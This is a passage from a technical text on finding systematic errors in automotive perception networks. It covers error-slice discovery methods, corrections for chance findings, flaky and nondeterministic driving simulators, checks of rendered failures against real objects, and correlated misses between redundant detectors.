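Other methods don't need a list of properties. Domino uses CLIP to place images in a space where similar images lie close together. It then uses their positions and the network's errors to divide them into overlapping clusters, whose images tend to share an appearance and an outcome, and looks for a phrase that fits each cluster. Spotlight clusters errors in a space taken from the final layers of the network under test, but doesn't describe the clusters. SVM FD trains a simple classifier in CLIP's space to separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

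Gannamaneni and colleagues ran all three methods on CelebA and compared each method's top group with the five weakest groups from the reference search. They measured overlap as IoU, counting images instead of pixels. The last column of the table is estimated from their overlap figures and group sizes.

| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Overlap with reference groups | Estimated share wearing hats |
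|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13–0.24 | about 36% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31–0.32 | about 80% |
| SVM FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11–0.16 | about 65% |

The researchers call the overlap quite low and suggest that the methods may have found weaknesses outside the listed properties. The last column points to a simpler explanation for two of the three methods. Spotlight's group overlaps the reference group "hat, not bald" by only 0.31, but the reference group, with 9,795 members, is more than twice as large. About four out of five people in Spotlight's group wore hats. Spotlight had found much the same weakness but kept mainly the hat wearers on whom the classifier failed. SVM FD described its group as people wearing hats.

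Domino's top group contained 64 percent of the classifier's failures, and its descriptions included "a photo of the vocalist person", which would hardly help an engineer decide which new pictures to collect. The classifier's error rate on the third group was 5.0 percent, slightly below the average of 5.6 percent, so that group was not a weakness.

Clustering methods need some way to tell a coherent group from a collection of unrelated failures. Yu and colleagues, whose formal condition for an error slice includes coherence, measure it by linking each image to its nearest neighbors:

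compactness = (links between images in the slice) / (number of images in the slice).

If each image has ten links and on average six of them lead to other members of the group, the compactness is 6. The algorithm searches for a group of limited size that maximizes the network's total loss plus a multiple of the number of these links. The researchers tested it on a benchmark whose makers had defined the weak groups in advance, and measured how many of the ten top-ranked images belonged to the right group. For weaknesses caused by rare kinds of image, 61 percent did, compared with 53 percent for Domino, 29 percent for Spotlight and 18 percent for another method, PlaneSpot.

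PlaneSpot does much better in the paper that introduced it, *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022). The researchers created artificial image collections and used them to train classifiers with known weaknesses. On this benchmark, PlaneSpot matched and often outperformed earlier methods, and experiments on real photographs supported the findings. The researchers also found that results depend on how many weaknesses a classifier has and which features define them. A method's rank on one benchmark is therefore a weak guide to its performance on a road dataset, particularly when the method's designers also chose the test.

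Object detectors pose a further problem because the network may miss only one of a dozen pedestrians in a street photograph. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters individual missed objects and false alarms, along with the area around each, instead of whole photographs. Language models then write an explanation of each cluster. Applied to four detectors, the system produced between 7 clusters (dogs) and 24 (people).

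Six engineers who work on driver assistance and automated driving tried VISLIX. One car detector had a cluster of errors at airports, where it mistook trucks and airplanes for cars. An engineer who inspected this cluster found that some of the errors were in the dataset's labels: "The model is identifying a car, but the labeler did not." Another engineer suspected that many of the chair detector's false alarms came from couches that annotators had labeled inconsistently. The written explanations were not always reliable. According to one, the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for dogs, but the more likely cause of the errors was that these objects partly hid real dogs.

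VISLIX also lets a user test a suspicion, but the test is weaker than it appears because it starts from the detector's errors. An engineer who suspected that the detector did badly in snow searched the errors for snowy scenes and adjusted the cutoff until he had five false alarms and eight misses. The system reported that 38 percent of the detections in this group were correct and that the detector had found 27 percent of the cars. These figures imply only three correct detections, which the system had added because they resembled the errors. A fair test would have started with all the cars in snow, whether or not the detector had found them.

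### Generating pictures of rare groups

A search through photographs can't find a weakness in a group that the photographs don't contain. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by generating the pictures. Their method, PromptAttack, combines properties into a sentence, passes it to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and runs the classifier on the resulting pictures.

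For minivans, the researchers varied viewpoint, size, color, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. Testing them all would have taken a lot of computation, so they chose 1,230 that included every combination of values for any three properties at least once. They generated 16 pictures for each, nearly 20,000 in total, and ranked the combinations by the classifier's median output so that a few badly drawn pictures would not determine the ranking.

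The search found that classifiers sometimes mistook a small orange minivan, seen from behind in front of a snowy forest, for a snowplow. One classifier, ViT-B/16, made this mistake in 300 of 1,000 pictures. Changing only the color, the weather or another single property did not mislead it. The researchers suggest that the mistake occurs because snowplows are often orange and found in snowy forests, and because a rear view hides the absence of a plow. SliceLine, as run in the experiments above, would have missed this combination because it searched only single properties and pairs.

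With generated images, the prompt serves as the ground truth. If the generator draws a snowplow when asked for a minivan, the test records an error when a classifier correctly labels the picture "snowplow". Metzen and colleagues call this a false positive systematic error and acknowledge that only a person looking at the pictures can reliably detect it. They offer indirect evidence that it was not the main cause of the errors here. A classifier called VGG16 labeled 25 percent of the pictures "snowplow", but a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, gave that label to only 1 percent of the same pictures, so most of them probably did show minivans.

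Metzen and colleagues also selected 16 real photographs that matched the description. VGG16 classified eight of them as snowplows, which supports the finding. But ConvNeXt-B classified six as snowplows, or 38 percent, compared with 1 percent of the generated pictures. Even allowing for the small sample, the error rate on generated pictures was a serious underestimate of how often this classifier would fail on real photographs. Either the photographs were harder in some respect that the generator did not reproduce, or some of them were ambiguous. Metzen and colleagues report no comparison set of ordinary minivan photographs, which would have shown how much of the error came from the orange paint and the snow.

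### How a search finds weaknesses by chance

Every method in this section examines many groups and reports the worst, which makes chance findings likely. Suppose a network has no systematic errors and misses 5 percent of pedestrians everywhere. Testers examine 200 separate groups of 100 people each. A typical group will have five misses, but the worst group will probably have at least 12. A tester who looked only at that group would conclude that the network misses such people more than twice as often as average. But if the tester checked another 100 people of the same kind, the expected number of misses would still be five.

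The BDD100k search was about this large, since six yes-or-no properties and ten bands of box size make 202 groups when taken singly and in pairs. If testers called a group weak whenever an error rate as high as its own had less than a 5 percent probability of arising by chance, about ten groups would qualify even in a network with no weaknesses. SliceLine's penalty for small groups removes some of these. Gannamaneni and colleagues do not report adjusting for the number of groups or checking the results on fresh photographs.

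The simplest adjustment is to divide the 5 percent by the number of groups, which here means requiring a probability below about 0.025 percent. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery under 5 percent, but it can discard real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. Testers sort the m probabilities from smallest to largest and find the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k / m.

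They then accept the first k groups. For just one of 102 groups to pass, its probability would have to be below 0.0005, but 20 groups could pass together if the twentieth-smallest probability were below 0.0098. Under the procedure's assumptions, on average no more than 5 percent of the accepted groups are false discoveries.

Testing fewer, better hypotheses can also limit false discoveries. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has language models propose conditions in which a detector might fail, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model then scores how well each object fits the condition, from 0 to 1. The method accepts a condition if errors become more common as the score rises. It produced 102 hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that had helped propose them, matched 74 percent to weaknesses that experts had defined. HiBug2, an earlier method that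 combines tags, produced 3,666 groups, of which 36 percent matched.

On the same benchmark, 73 percent of the ten top-ranked objects for each weakness belonged to the right group, compared with 63 percent for HiBug2. The benchmark covers more than 12,000 images and took 1,500 hours of human labeling. It is easier than it appears because Zhang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer for every object outside the defined weaknesses. This removed the scattered errors that, on ordinary data, produce apparent weaknesses by chance.

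The acceptance rule slides a window over the ranked objects, measures how steeply errors rise within each window, and keeps the steepest value. Because a window may contain as few as five objects, some windows will show a steep rise by accident. The researchers also tried a stricter version based on rank correlation and a significance test, and it performed about as well (0.78 against 0.77 on a measure that combines precision and recall). The stricter version's results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which makes it the better choice for a safety test.

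### Checking a group on fresh images

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw the right conclusion from such searches. They trained a network to recognize objects in everyday photographs and ran Domino and PlaneSpot on images it had not seen in training. They showed the resulting groups, along with random collections of errors for comparison, to 15 computer science students with experience in machine learning. For every group, a student had to describe what the network did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

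The 15 students wrote 180 descriptions. The researchers searched for images that fitted each one and counted it as correct if the network's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object as a whole. They found enough images to check 136 descriptions:

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

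Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the conclusions would have led engineers to collect the wrong data.

Descriptions that fitted most of the images in a group were no more likely to identify a real weakness. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for all descriptions based on the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithms favor images that the network got wrong, so they can leave out similar images that it handled well. The same selection effect applied to the slice of night scenes from BDD100k. It is also a reason for caution about compactness, which measures how alike the images in a group are, not whether the network also fails on similar images outside the group. The three students who looked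 at each group all gave it the same meaning in only 25 percent of cases.

The check may have been slightly lenient, because the researchers drew the matching images from the same pool that the algorithms had searched, so some of the original failures could have counted again. They also used CLIP to find images close to each description, which favors clear examples over borderline ones.

A stricter check would fix the group's description in advance and test it on photographs from other streets or other days. People, not CLIP, should decide who belongs to the group, without knowing whom the network detected. This takes far less work than labeling the whole dataset, and it makes the correction formula unnecessary. For partly hidden pedestrians in sharp images, the worst group on BDD100k, 300 new examples would be enough. If the group's true error rate is 22 percent, the network should get about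 66 of them wrong. At the average rate of 5.7 percent, it would get about 17 wrong, and more than 30 would be very unlikely.

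## Repeating a simulated failure in another simulator and with real objects

When a network misses a pedestrian in a simulator, the simulator may be the cause, which isn't possible when the network fails on a photograph from a real camera. Testers can check by repeating the test in the same simulator, in another simulator and with physical objects.

### The same simulator, run again

CARLA and several other driving simulators run on game engines, which repeatedly read the inputs, calculate how everything moves and draw the image. Engine developers want this loop to be fast, and players don't mind if a crash looks different the second time. The difference may matter a great deal in a safety test. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) measured how much repeated runs differ in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*.

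The researchers set up six tests at a T-junction in CARLA, three with a collision and three without. All the vehicles and pedestrians followed preset points 10 cm apart. The physics calculation advanced in fixed steps of 0.05 seconds, and the simulator ran in synchronous mode, in which it waits for the controlling program before each update. They ran each test 1,000 times and logged every position ten times a second. They also loaded the computer's processors with other work, up to about 95 percent of capacity.

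For each moment of a test, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of each position across the runs. The table gives the largest value in each test. They had decided beforehand that 1 cm was acceptable, since a larger spread could make it hard to tell a collision from a near miss.

| Test | Collision | Largest deviation, all runs | Largest deviation, load up to 75% and before any collision |
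|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | No | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles | Yes | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian | No | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian | Yes | 59 cm | under 0.001 cm |
| Two pedestrians | No | under 0.001 cm | under 0.001 cm |
| Two pedestrians | Yes | under 0.001 cm | under 0.001 cm |

A fixed time step and preset routes were not enough to make the vehicles repeat their paths. The vehicles stayed within 1 cm only when there had been no collision and the load was below about 75 percent. After a collision, they deviated at any load. In one test, even a car not involved in the collision began to deviate about five seconds later. Chance and colleagues therefore advise testers to stop at the first collision and keep the load below 75 percent.

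Even their strict measure can hide a rare error. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 cm. If those three were off by exactly 10 cm, the standard deviation would be

10 × √(0.003 × 0.997) ≈ 0.5 cm,

which is within the tolerance. Testers who care about single bad runs should also report the largest distance between any run and the average. They also need many runs, because a fault that occurs in 3 of 1,000 runs has a 74 percent chance of not appearing in the first 100.

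### Where the variation comes from

Physics timing is one cause of differences between repeated runs. Many games use the duration of the last frame as the next time step, so a computer that slows down for a moment calculates the motion in coarser steps and gets a slightly different result. A fixed step removes this problem. But if the engine draws an image between two physics updates, it may have to estimate where objects are, and Chance and colleagues warn that this could affect tests of perception.

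Thread scheduling is harder to control. A simulator divides its work into concurrent threads, and the operating system decides when each one runs. A change in their timing can change the order in which numbers are added, which can alter the last digit of a rounded sum, and a collision can magnify the difference. Processor load makes this worse because more programs compete for the same processors. When the researchers gave the simulator priority over other programs, the variation at 75 percent load fell considerably but did not disappear. They suspect that scheduling is a major contributor but did not prove it.

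Some variation comes from the random numbers that simulators use for weather, traffic and the routes of background pedestrians. A random-number generator produces the same sequence again only if testers set its starting value, called the seed. An unset seed is the easiest cause to fix, but it is also easy to overlook because each program connected to the simulator may have its own seed.

The study measured positions without running a perception network, so it does not show how often such variation changes a detection. A shift of a few centimeters moves a distant pedestrian by less than a pixel in the image, which will usually make no difference but might change a borderline detection.

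### From different paths to different verdicts

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested complete driving systems in closed loop in two simulators, CARLA and BeamNG. They ran each randomly generated test ten times, with both simulators in synchronous mode. They fixed CARLA's traffic lights, traffic seed and vehicle models, but BeamNG offered no way to fix the other vehicles' models.

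Each test had up to four requirements: stay in lane, keep clear of other vehicles, keep clear of fixed objects and the sidewalk, and reach the destination. The researchers judged flakiness separately for each requirement, so most rows of the table give a range.

| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
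| CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver in traffic | 1,000 | 22–66% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |

These figures come from the paper's summary of its results, but its introduction gives 74 percent as the highest rate. In one Pylot test, the car hit a bicycle in one run and avoided it in another that started from the same scene.

Tests of CARLA's built-in driver were flaky even though it uses no deep neural network, so perception networks can't be the only source of flakiness. They may still add to it. Pylot passes the output of several networks to a conventional controller, while Transfuser is a single network that turns sensor data into driving commands. Amini and colleagues suggest that the simulator delivers slightly different images on each run, and that Pylot's controller corrects some of the resulting errors. This is plausible, but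 the two systems differ in many other ways, and Transfuser had only 100 tests.

Running a test twice is a poor check for flakiness. Amini and colleagues looked for tests in which a measured distance varied noticeably over ten runs, whether or not the verdict changed. The first two runs revealed only 37 percent of these tests for CARLA's built-in driver, 44 percent for Pylot and 71 percent for BeamNG. Five runs revealed 75, 77 and 93 percent. These percentages are probably too high, because some tests that looked stable over ten runs would have varied over a hundred.

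The researchers also compared a random search that ran each test once with one that ran it ten times and kept the worst result. The single-run search recorded no cases of CARLA's built-in driver failing to keep clear of other vehicles, while the ten-run search recorded 645. These counts are hard to reconcile, because each search covered 1,000 tests. If at least one run in ten fails in 645 of 1,000 tests, then at least 6.45 percent of all runs fail, and 1,000 single runs should produce about 65 failures or more. The search stored the worst result so far at every step, so the totals may count one early failure many times. Ten runs give a flaky test more chances to fail, but the published counts don't reliably show how many more failures testers would find.

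Some researchers remove flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of its simulated driving tests were flaky and excluded them from its dataset. Removing them is convenient for training a model but risky in a safety test, because scenarios near the limit of what a system can handle are especially likely to give mixed results. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 randomly chosen flaky tests and found that the simulation broke the laws of physics in only one. The others showed unstable driving or small differences between ordinary-looking runs, and the researchers argue that testers should investigate such cases.

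Recent studies still find that repeated simulations can give different results. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) re-examined the problem in CARLA in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), they found a third of the driving scenarios potentially flaky, with causes including simulator bugs and the rendering engine. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) also lists physics calculations, rendering and concurrency (threads running at the same time) as sources of variation. Chance and colleagues note that some commercial simulators claim to be fully deterministic. A buyer can test this claim by running one scene a thousand times under load.

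### A scenario that fails in seven runs out of ten

Suppose a simulated pedestrian steps out from behind a van, and the network under test has to detect her before the car comes within 20 meters of her. The network fails in 7 of 10 runs.

The network can therefore fail in this scenario, and the best estimate of its failure rate is 70 percent. But with only ten runs, the 95 percent confidence interval extends from about 35 to 93 percent, so the runs don't establish that the network fails more than half the time. A network with a true failure rate of 50 percent would fail in seven or more of ten runs about 17 percent of the time. It would fail in 21 or more of 30 runs, the same share, only about 2 percent of the time.

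The number of runs to plan depends on the purpose. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs with probability p, testers need n runs such that

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To estimate a failure rate to within a margin d at 95 percent confidence, they need roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

| Purpose | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| See a failure that occurs in 70% of runs | 3 |
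| See a failure that occurs in 35% of runs | 7 |
| See a failure that occurs in 5% of runs | 59 |
| See a failure that occurs in 0.3% of runs | about 1,000 |
| Estimate a rate near 70% to within 10 points | 81 |
| Estimate a rate near 70% to within 5 points | 323 |
| Show after a repair that the rate is below 5% | 59, all without a failure |
| Show after a repair that the rate is below 1% | 299, all without a failure |

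Amini and colleagues' Pylot tests took 5.6 minutes each on average, so 59 runs would take about five and a half hours and 299 runs more than a day. They trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky. The classifiers caught at least 76 percent of the flaky tests, and at least 89 percent of the tests they flagged were flaky. Testers could use such a classifier to decide which scenarios to run again, though it would not estimate the failure rate.

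The formulas assume that the runs are independent. Ten runs in a row on one busy computer may all share a timing problem, so testers should spread them over different times and loads.

Reporting only a failing run would lead readers to assume that the scenario always fails. An engineer who reran it once would have a 30 percent chance of seeing a pass. If the engineer had changed the network in the meantime, the pass would look like a successful repair. Even ten passes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

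The problem grows with the number of scenarios. Suppose testers run 1,000 scenarios ten times each, and a simulator fault causes a failure in 1 percent of runs, regardless of the scenario. About 96 scenarios will fail at least once. A report that listed only the failing runs would make the simulator fault look like 96 weaknesses in the network. If it gave the number of failures out of ten, nearly all the entries would read "1 of 10", and most of those scenarios would not fail again when rerun.

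A failure rate of 70 percent means that, in 70 percent of runs, timing variations in one simulator on one computer produced images on which the network failed. It does not measure the chance of a failure on the road. On a faster computer, the same scenario might fail in 20 percent of runs or in all of them.

The network under test is fixed, so the failing and passing runs almost certainly gave it different images. Testers who saved the images can compare them and might find that the network fails whenever the pedestrian appears two frames later than usual. They could then control that delay and replace the flaky test with two stable ones, a test with the earlier appearance that the network passes and a test with the later appearance that it fails.

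### What to record for a rerun

Chance and colleagues list many of the settings needed to repeat a simulated test, and the other studies add more. Repeating a perception test also requires the network's version, the images and the scoring rule.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Versions of the simulator, game engine and graphics driver | A new version can change the physics or the images |
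| Map, weather, time of day, textures and 3D models | They determine what the camera sees |
| Starting position, route and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian | A random choice of route or vehicle type changes the scene |
| Time step, synchronous mode and every random seed | They control the order and size of the simulator's updates |
| Position, resolution, frame rate and noise settings of each sensor | Two simulators may have different defaults |
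| Computer model, processor load and number of lost messages | Load and lost messages can change the result |
| Exact network weights and the steps that prepare its input | A retrained network is a different test subject |
| Ground truth, pass rule and time at which the test stops | Without them, two testers may score the same run differently |
| Time-stamped positions, camera images and network output for every run | They show where two runs first diverged |
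| Number of runs and the result of each, including the passes | Readers need them to calculate a failure rate |

Saved images take up a lot of storage, but testers can use them to rerun the network without the simulator, as they could with camera images from a failed track test. If the network now detects a pedestrian it missed during the test, the fault probably lies in how the images reached it then. For example, some may have arrived late.

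Replaying the saved images cannot show what would have happened after a different detection. In a full driving test, the car reacts to what the network reports, so a different detection early on changes every later image. Testers need the saved images to check what the network did and the simulator to see how a different detection would have changed the drive.

### The same scenarios in a second simulator

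A simulator can produce the same result every time and still be wrong. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) took failures from one commercial simulator and tried them in another, using PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns a driver of pedestrians but does not brake. PeVi uses a sensor to locate objects near the car's path and a camera to determine whether they are pedestrians.

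The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. The researchers removed buildings and shadows to make the two versions as similar as possible. Five numbers defined a scenario: the car's speed (up to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point.

The search for dangerous scenarios used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that pursues several goals at once. The algorithm scores ten initial scenarios, combines and alters the better ones to make new scenarios, and repeats. Here it favored scenarios in which the pedestrian came close to the car and to the warning area in front of it, with little time left before a collision. Each simulator ran forty searches of 150 minutes, which produced 400 scenarios per simulator.

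The researchers called a scenario critical if the pedestrian came within 1 meter or half a second of the car, and counted a failure if PeVi also missed the pedestrian. All 800 scenarios were critical. PeVi failed in a similar number from each simulator, 229 of the 400 from PreScan and 236 of the 400 from Pro-SiVIC. The researchers then ran each set of scenarios in the other simulator.

| Result in the original simulator | Scenarios | Missed in the other simulator | Detected, still critical | No longer critical |
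|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed in PreScan | 229 | 78 | 45 | 106 |
| Detected in PreScan | 171 | 38 | 114 | 19 |
| Missed in Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 | 0 | 24 |
| Detected in Pro-SiVIC | 164 | 0 | 64 | 100 |

Only 34 percent of the PreScan failures recurred in Pro-SiVIC, compared with 90 percent in the other direction. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other because the two simulators calculate motion differently, so we can learn little about perception from these cases. In the other 45, the situation was still dangerous but PeVi detected the pedestrian.

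Looking only at scenarios that stayed critical gives a better comparison of detection. PeVi's result changed in 83 (30 percent) of the 275 such scenarios from PreScan and in none of the 276 from Pro-SiVIC. The agreement between two simulators therefore depends heavily on which scenarios testers compare. Each search was guided by its own simulator's distances and sensor readings, so it could favor scenarios in which that simulator behaves unusually. A random sample from the allowed speeds, directions and starting points would give a fairer measure of agreement.

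In both simulators, PeVi failed whenever the car in a generated scenario traveled at 72 km/h or more. Other patterns differed, with high speed accounting for most failures in PreScan and the pedestrian's direction and speed describing most of them in Pro-SiVIC. An individual failure can thus fail to recur in a second simulator even though the condition behind it still causes failures there. Testers should compare failure rates within a slice as well as single scenarios, because the condition matters more for a systematic error.

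Even the failure at high speed may not come from PeVi's camera software. The sensor stage could also be at fault, because PeVi sends an object to the camera stage only when the sensor places it near the warning area and a collision seems close. The simulators' sensor models differed widely. When the researchers ran the Pro-SiVIC scenarios in PreScan, the shortest time to collision differed between the simulators by more than 3.5 seconds in nearly half of the scenarios. The distance between the pedestrian and the warning area was more consistent, differing by at most 1 meter in 87 percent.

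The scenes also still differed in appearance. The pedestrian was a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, with different clothes and a different running style, and Pro-SiVIC had mountains on the horizon. Any of these differences could have affected the camera stage, so a change in PeVi's result does not show which simulator is closer to reality.

The second simulator had its own repeatability problem. About 20 percent of the messages from Pro-SiVIC never reached PeVi, so the researchers ran each scenario there 20 times and used the most common measurements. This gives a stable result but discards the failure rate. If they treated detections the same way, a scenario in which PeVi missed the pedestrian in 9 of 20 runs would have counted as a detection.

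Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators and relying mainly on results that hold in more than one. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) offers some support for this. It tested a lane-keeping model in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized failures that appeared in both. The combination predicted failures on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system, better than either simulator did alone. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) notes that, apart from discarding the tests, researchers have proposed few other remedies for flaky simulations.

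It makes sense to investigate failures that occur in two simulators first, but not to discard the rest. Testers who kept only the PreScan failures that recurred in Pro-SiVIC would have discarded 45 dangerous scenarios in which PeVi missed the pedestrian in one simulator but not the other. Two simulators can also agree because they share a simplification. If both draw clothing without reflective material, neither will reveal the failure that IIHS found on its test track.

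### Rendered objects and real ones

Repeating the scene with real objects removes the simulator from the test. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) did this with household objects and an image classifier. Its software, also called 3DB, places a 3D model of an object in a virtual setting and changes one or more conditions, such as the object's position, its surface or the background. It then renders each version as an image, runs the classifier on it and records the predictions.

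Leclerc and colleagues noticed that their classifier, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs, recognized a mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so the researchers suspected that the classifier relied partly on the contents. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and kept everything else the same. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7 percent of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water shifted its answers toward "bucket".

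This is good evidence of a cause within the simulation. To find out whether such results hold outside it, the researchers used 3D models of a real studio room and of objects they could put in it. For each object, they chose ten rendered scenes, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then placed the real object in the same position in the room and used a phone app to line up the photograph with the rendering. In 85 percent of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the rendering or wrong on both.

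Half of the chosen scenes were failures in the simulator, so a simulator with no predictive value would have matched reality about 50 percent of the time. The actual match rate of 85 percent closes 70 percent of the gap between that level and perfect agreement. Matches were more common for objects with simple surfaces, such as a bowl or a sandal, than for metal ones such as a hammer. Leclerc and colleagues suggest better models of metal surfaces might help. Reflective strips could pose a similar difficulty.

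A simulator that agrees with reality on 85 percent of scenes can still miss most real failures. Suppose the figure applies equally to scenes the network gets right and scenes it gets wrong, and the network fails on 50 of 1,000 rendered scenes. About 42 of these would also be failures in reality, but so would about 142 of the 950 scenes that the network passed in the simulator. The simulation would have found fewer than a quarter of the real failures. The true share is probably higher for a network that rarely fails, since most of its passes will be easy scenes on which the simulator and reality agree. To measure it, testers would have to re-create a random sample of the passes as well as the failures.

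A single 3D model can also give a false impression of a whole class. The classifier recognized the rendered bowl in only 17.5 percent of images on a plain white background, but it recognized 84 percent of ImageNet's photographs of bowls. A tester who saw only the renderings might report a weakness with bowls in general, when the problem was that particular bowl or the way the software rendered it. The same caution applies to the weak pedestrian figure in CARLA. To check that finding, researchers could dress one dummy like the weak figure and another like one of the stronger figures, then photograph them side by side on a track at the recorded distances.

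The 3DB experiment used still objects indoors and a classifier that only had to name them. Traffic adds motion, weather, glare and distance, and a detector also has to find the pedestrian in a cluttered scene. The 85 percent figure therefore can't be applied to a driving simulator, but testers could use the same method. They could choose rendered failures and successes, re-create both on a track, and report the agreement separately for each.

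Neural reconstruction is another way to narrow the gap. A neural network uses camera images from a recorded drive, often with lidar data, to build a model of the street that software can render from new positions. This could make rendered streets look more like real ones and improve on the agreement that Leclerc and colleagues found. It would not by itself remove the nondeterminism, because thread scheduling and processor load can still change how vehicles move through the reconstructed street.

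Reconstruction makes it much easier to compare a network's detections on simulated and real images, because testers can render the street from the original camera position and use the recorded image as the real counterpart. Detections that match there may differ a few meters to the side, where the software has to fill in surfaces the camera never saw. A second drive recorded in another lane of the same street would supply real images for that comparison.

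## Errors shared by separately trained networks

A failure that recurs in a second simulator and with real objects may still be specific to one set of trained weights. If so, a second network running alongside the first might detect the pedestrians that the first misses. A second network will help much less if separately trained networks fail on the same pedestrians.

### How often two detectors miss the same object

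Suppose a car has two detectors, each of which misses 1 percent of pedestrians, and brakes if either one reports a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same pedestrian in 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 percent, of cases. But a pedestrian who is far away or half hidden is hard for both. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the misses coincide, from 0 for independent misses to 1 for detectors that always miss the same people. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, give the general formula, where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates:

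P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two detectors each miss 1 percent of people and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both miss the same person with probability 0.0001 + 0.3 × 0.0099, or about 0.31 percent. The second detector still catches 69 percent of the people the first one misses, so it is worth having, but joint misses are 31 times as common as they would be if the misses were independent.

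| Correlation | Both detectors miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31 times |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60 times |
| 1 | 1% | 100 times |

A shared systematic error is enough to cause a correlation. In the earlier example, a network missed 40 percent of people pushing bicycles and 3.5 percent of everyone else. Suppose a second network has the same two miss rates, and the networks miss people independently within each group. Both would then miss

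0.04 × 0.40² + 0.96 × 0.035² ≈ 0.0076,

or 0.76 percent of all pedestrians, three times the 0.25 percent expected from two independent miss rates of 5 percent. The correlation would be about 0.11. People with bicycles would make up 32 percent of each network's misses but 84 percent of the joint misses, so testers looking for systematic errors could start with the objects that two networks both miss.

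*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) points out that no voting rule can recover an object that every detector misses. In its example, an image contains a person that both detectors find, a bicycle that only one finds and a dog that neither finds. A system that combines their outputs misses the dog whether it accepts any detection or requires both detectors to agree. Accepting any detection keeps the bicycle, along with every false alarm from either detector. Requiring agreement removes many false alarms but also loses the bicycle.

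### Networks trained on separate data

Gottschalk and colleagues, at the University of Wuppertal, measured how strongly the errors of real networks correlate. They trained small image classifiers on two standard datasets, using handwritten letters from EMNIST (26 classes) and small color photographs from CIFAR10 (ten classes). They trained the networks in pairs and varied whether the two learned from the same images or separate ones, had the same architecture or different ones (two or three convolutional layers), and drew their random starting weights by the same rule or different rules. They trained each combination ten times.

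The table compares the two extremes. The last column follows from the formula above.

| Images | Pair of networks | Correlation of errors | Average error rate | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same data, architecture and starting rule | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% |
| Letters | All three different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% |
| Photographs | Same data, architecture and starting rule | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% |
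| Photographs | All three different | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the starting rule made almost no difference to the correlation between the networks' errors. Training on separate data lowered the correlation, but the networks also became less accurate. As a result, both networks in a pair were wrong on the same input as often as pairs trained on the same data for letters, and more often for photographs. A low correlation is therefore a poor goal in itself.

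The loss of accuracy is odd. According to the paper, every network trained on half of the available data to make the comparison fair, so a network's accuracy should not depend on whether its partner used the same half. The networks with separate data may have learned from fewer images, which could explain part of the drop in correlation.

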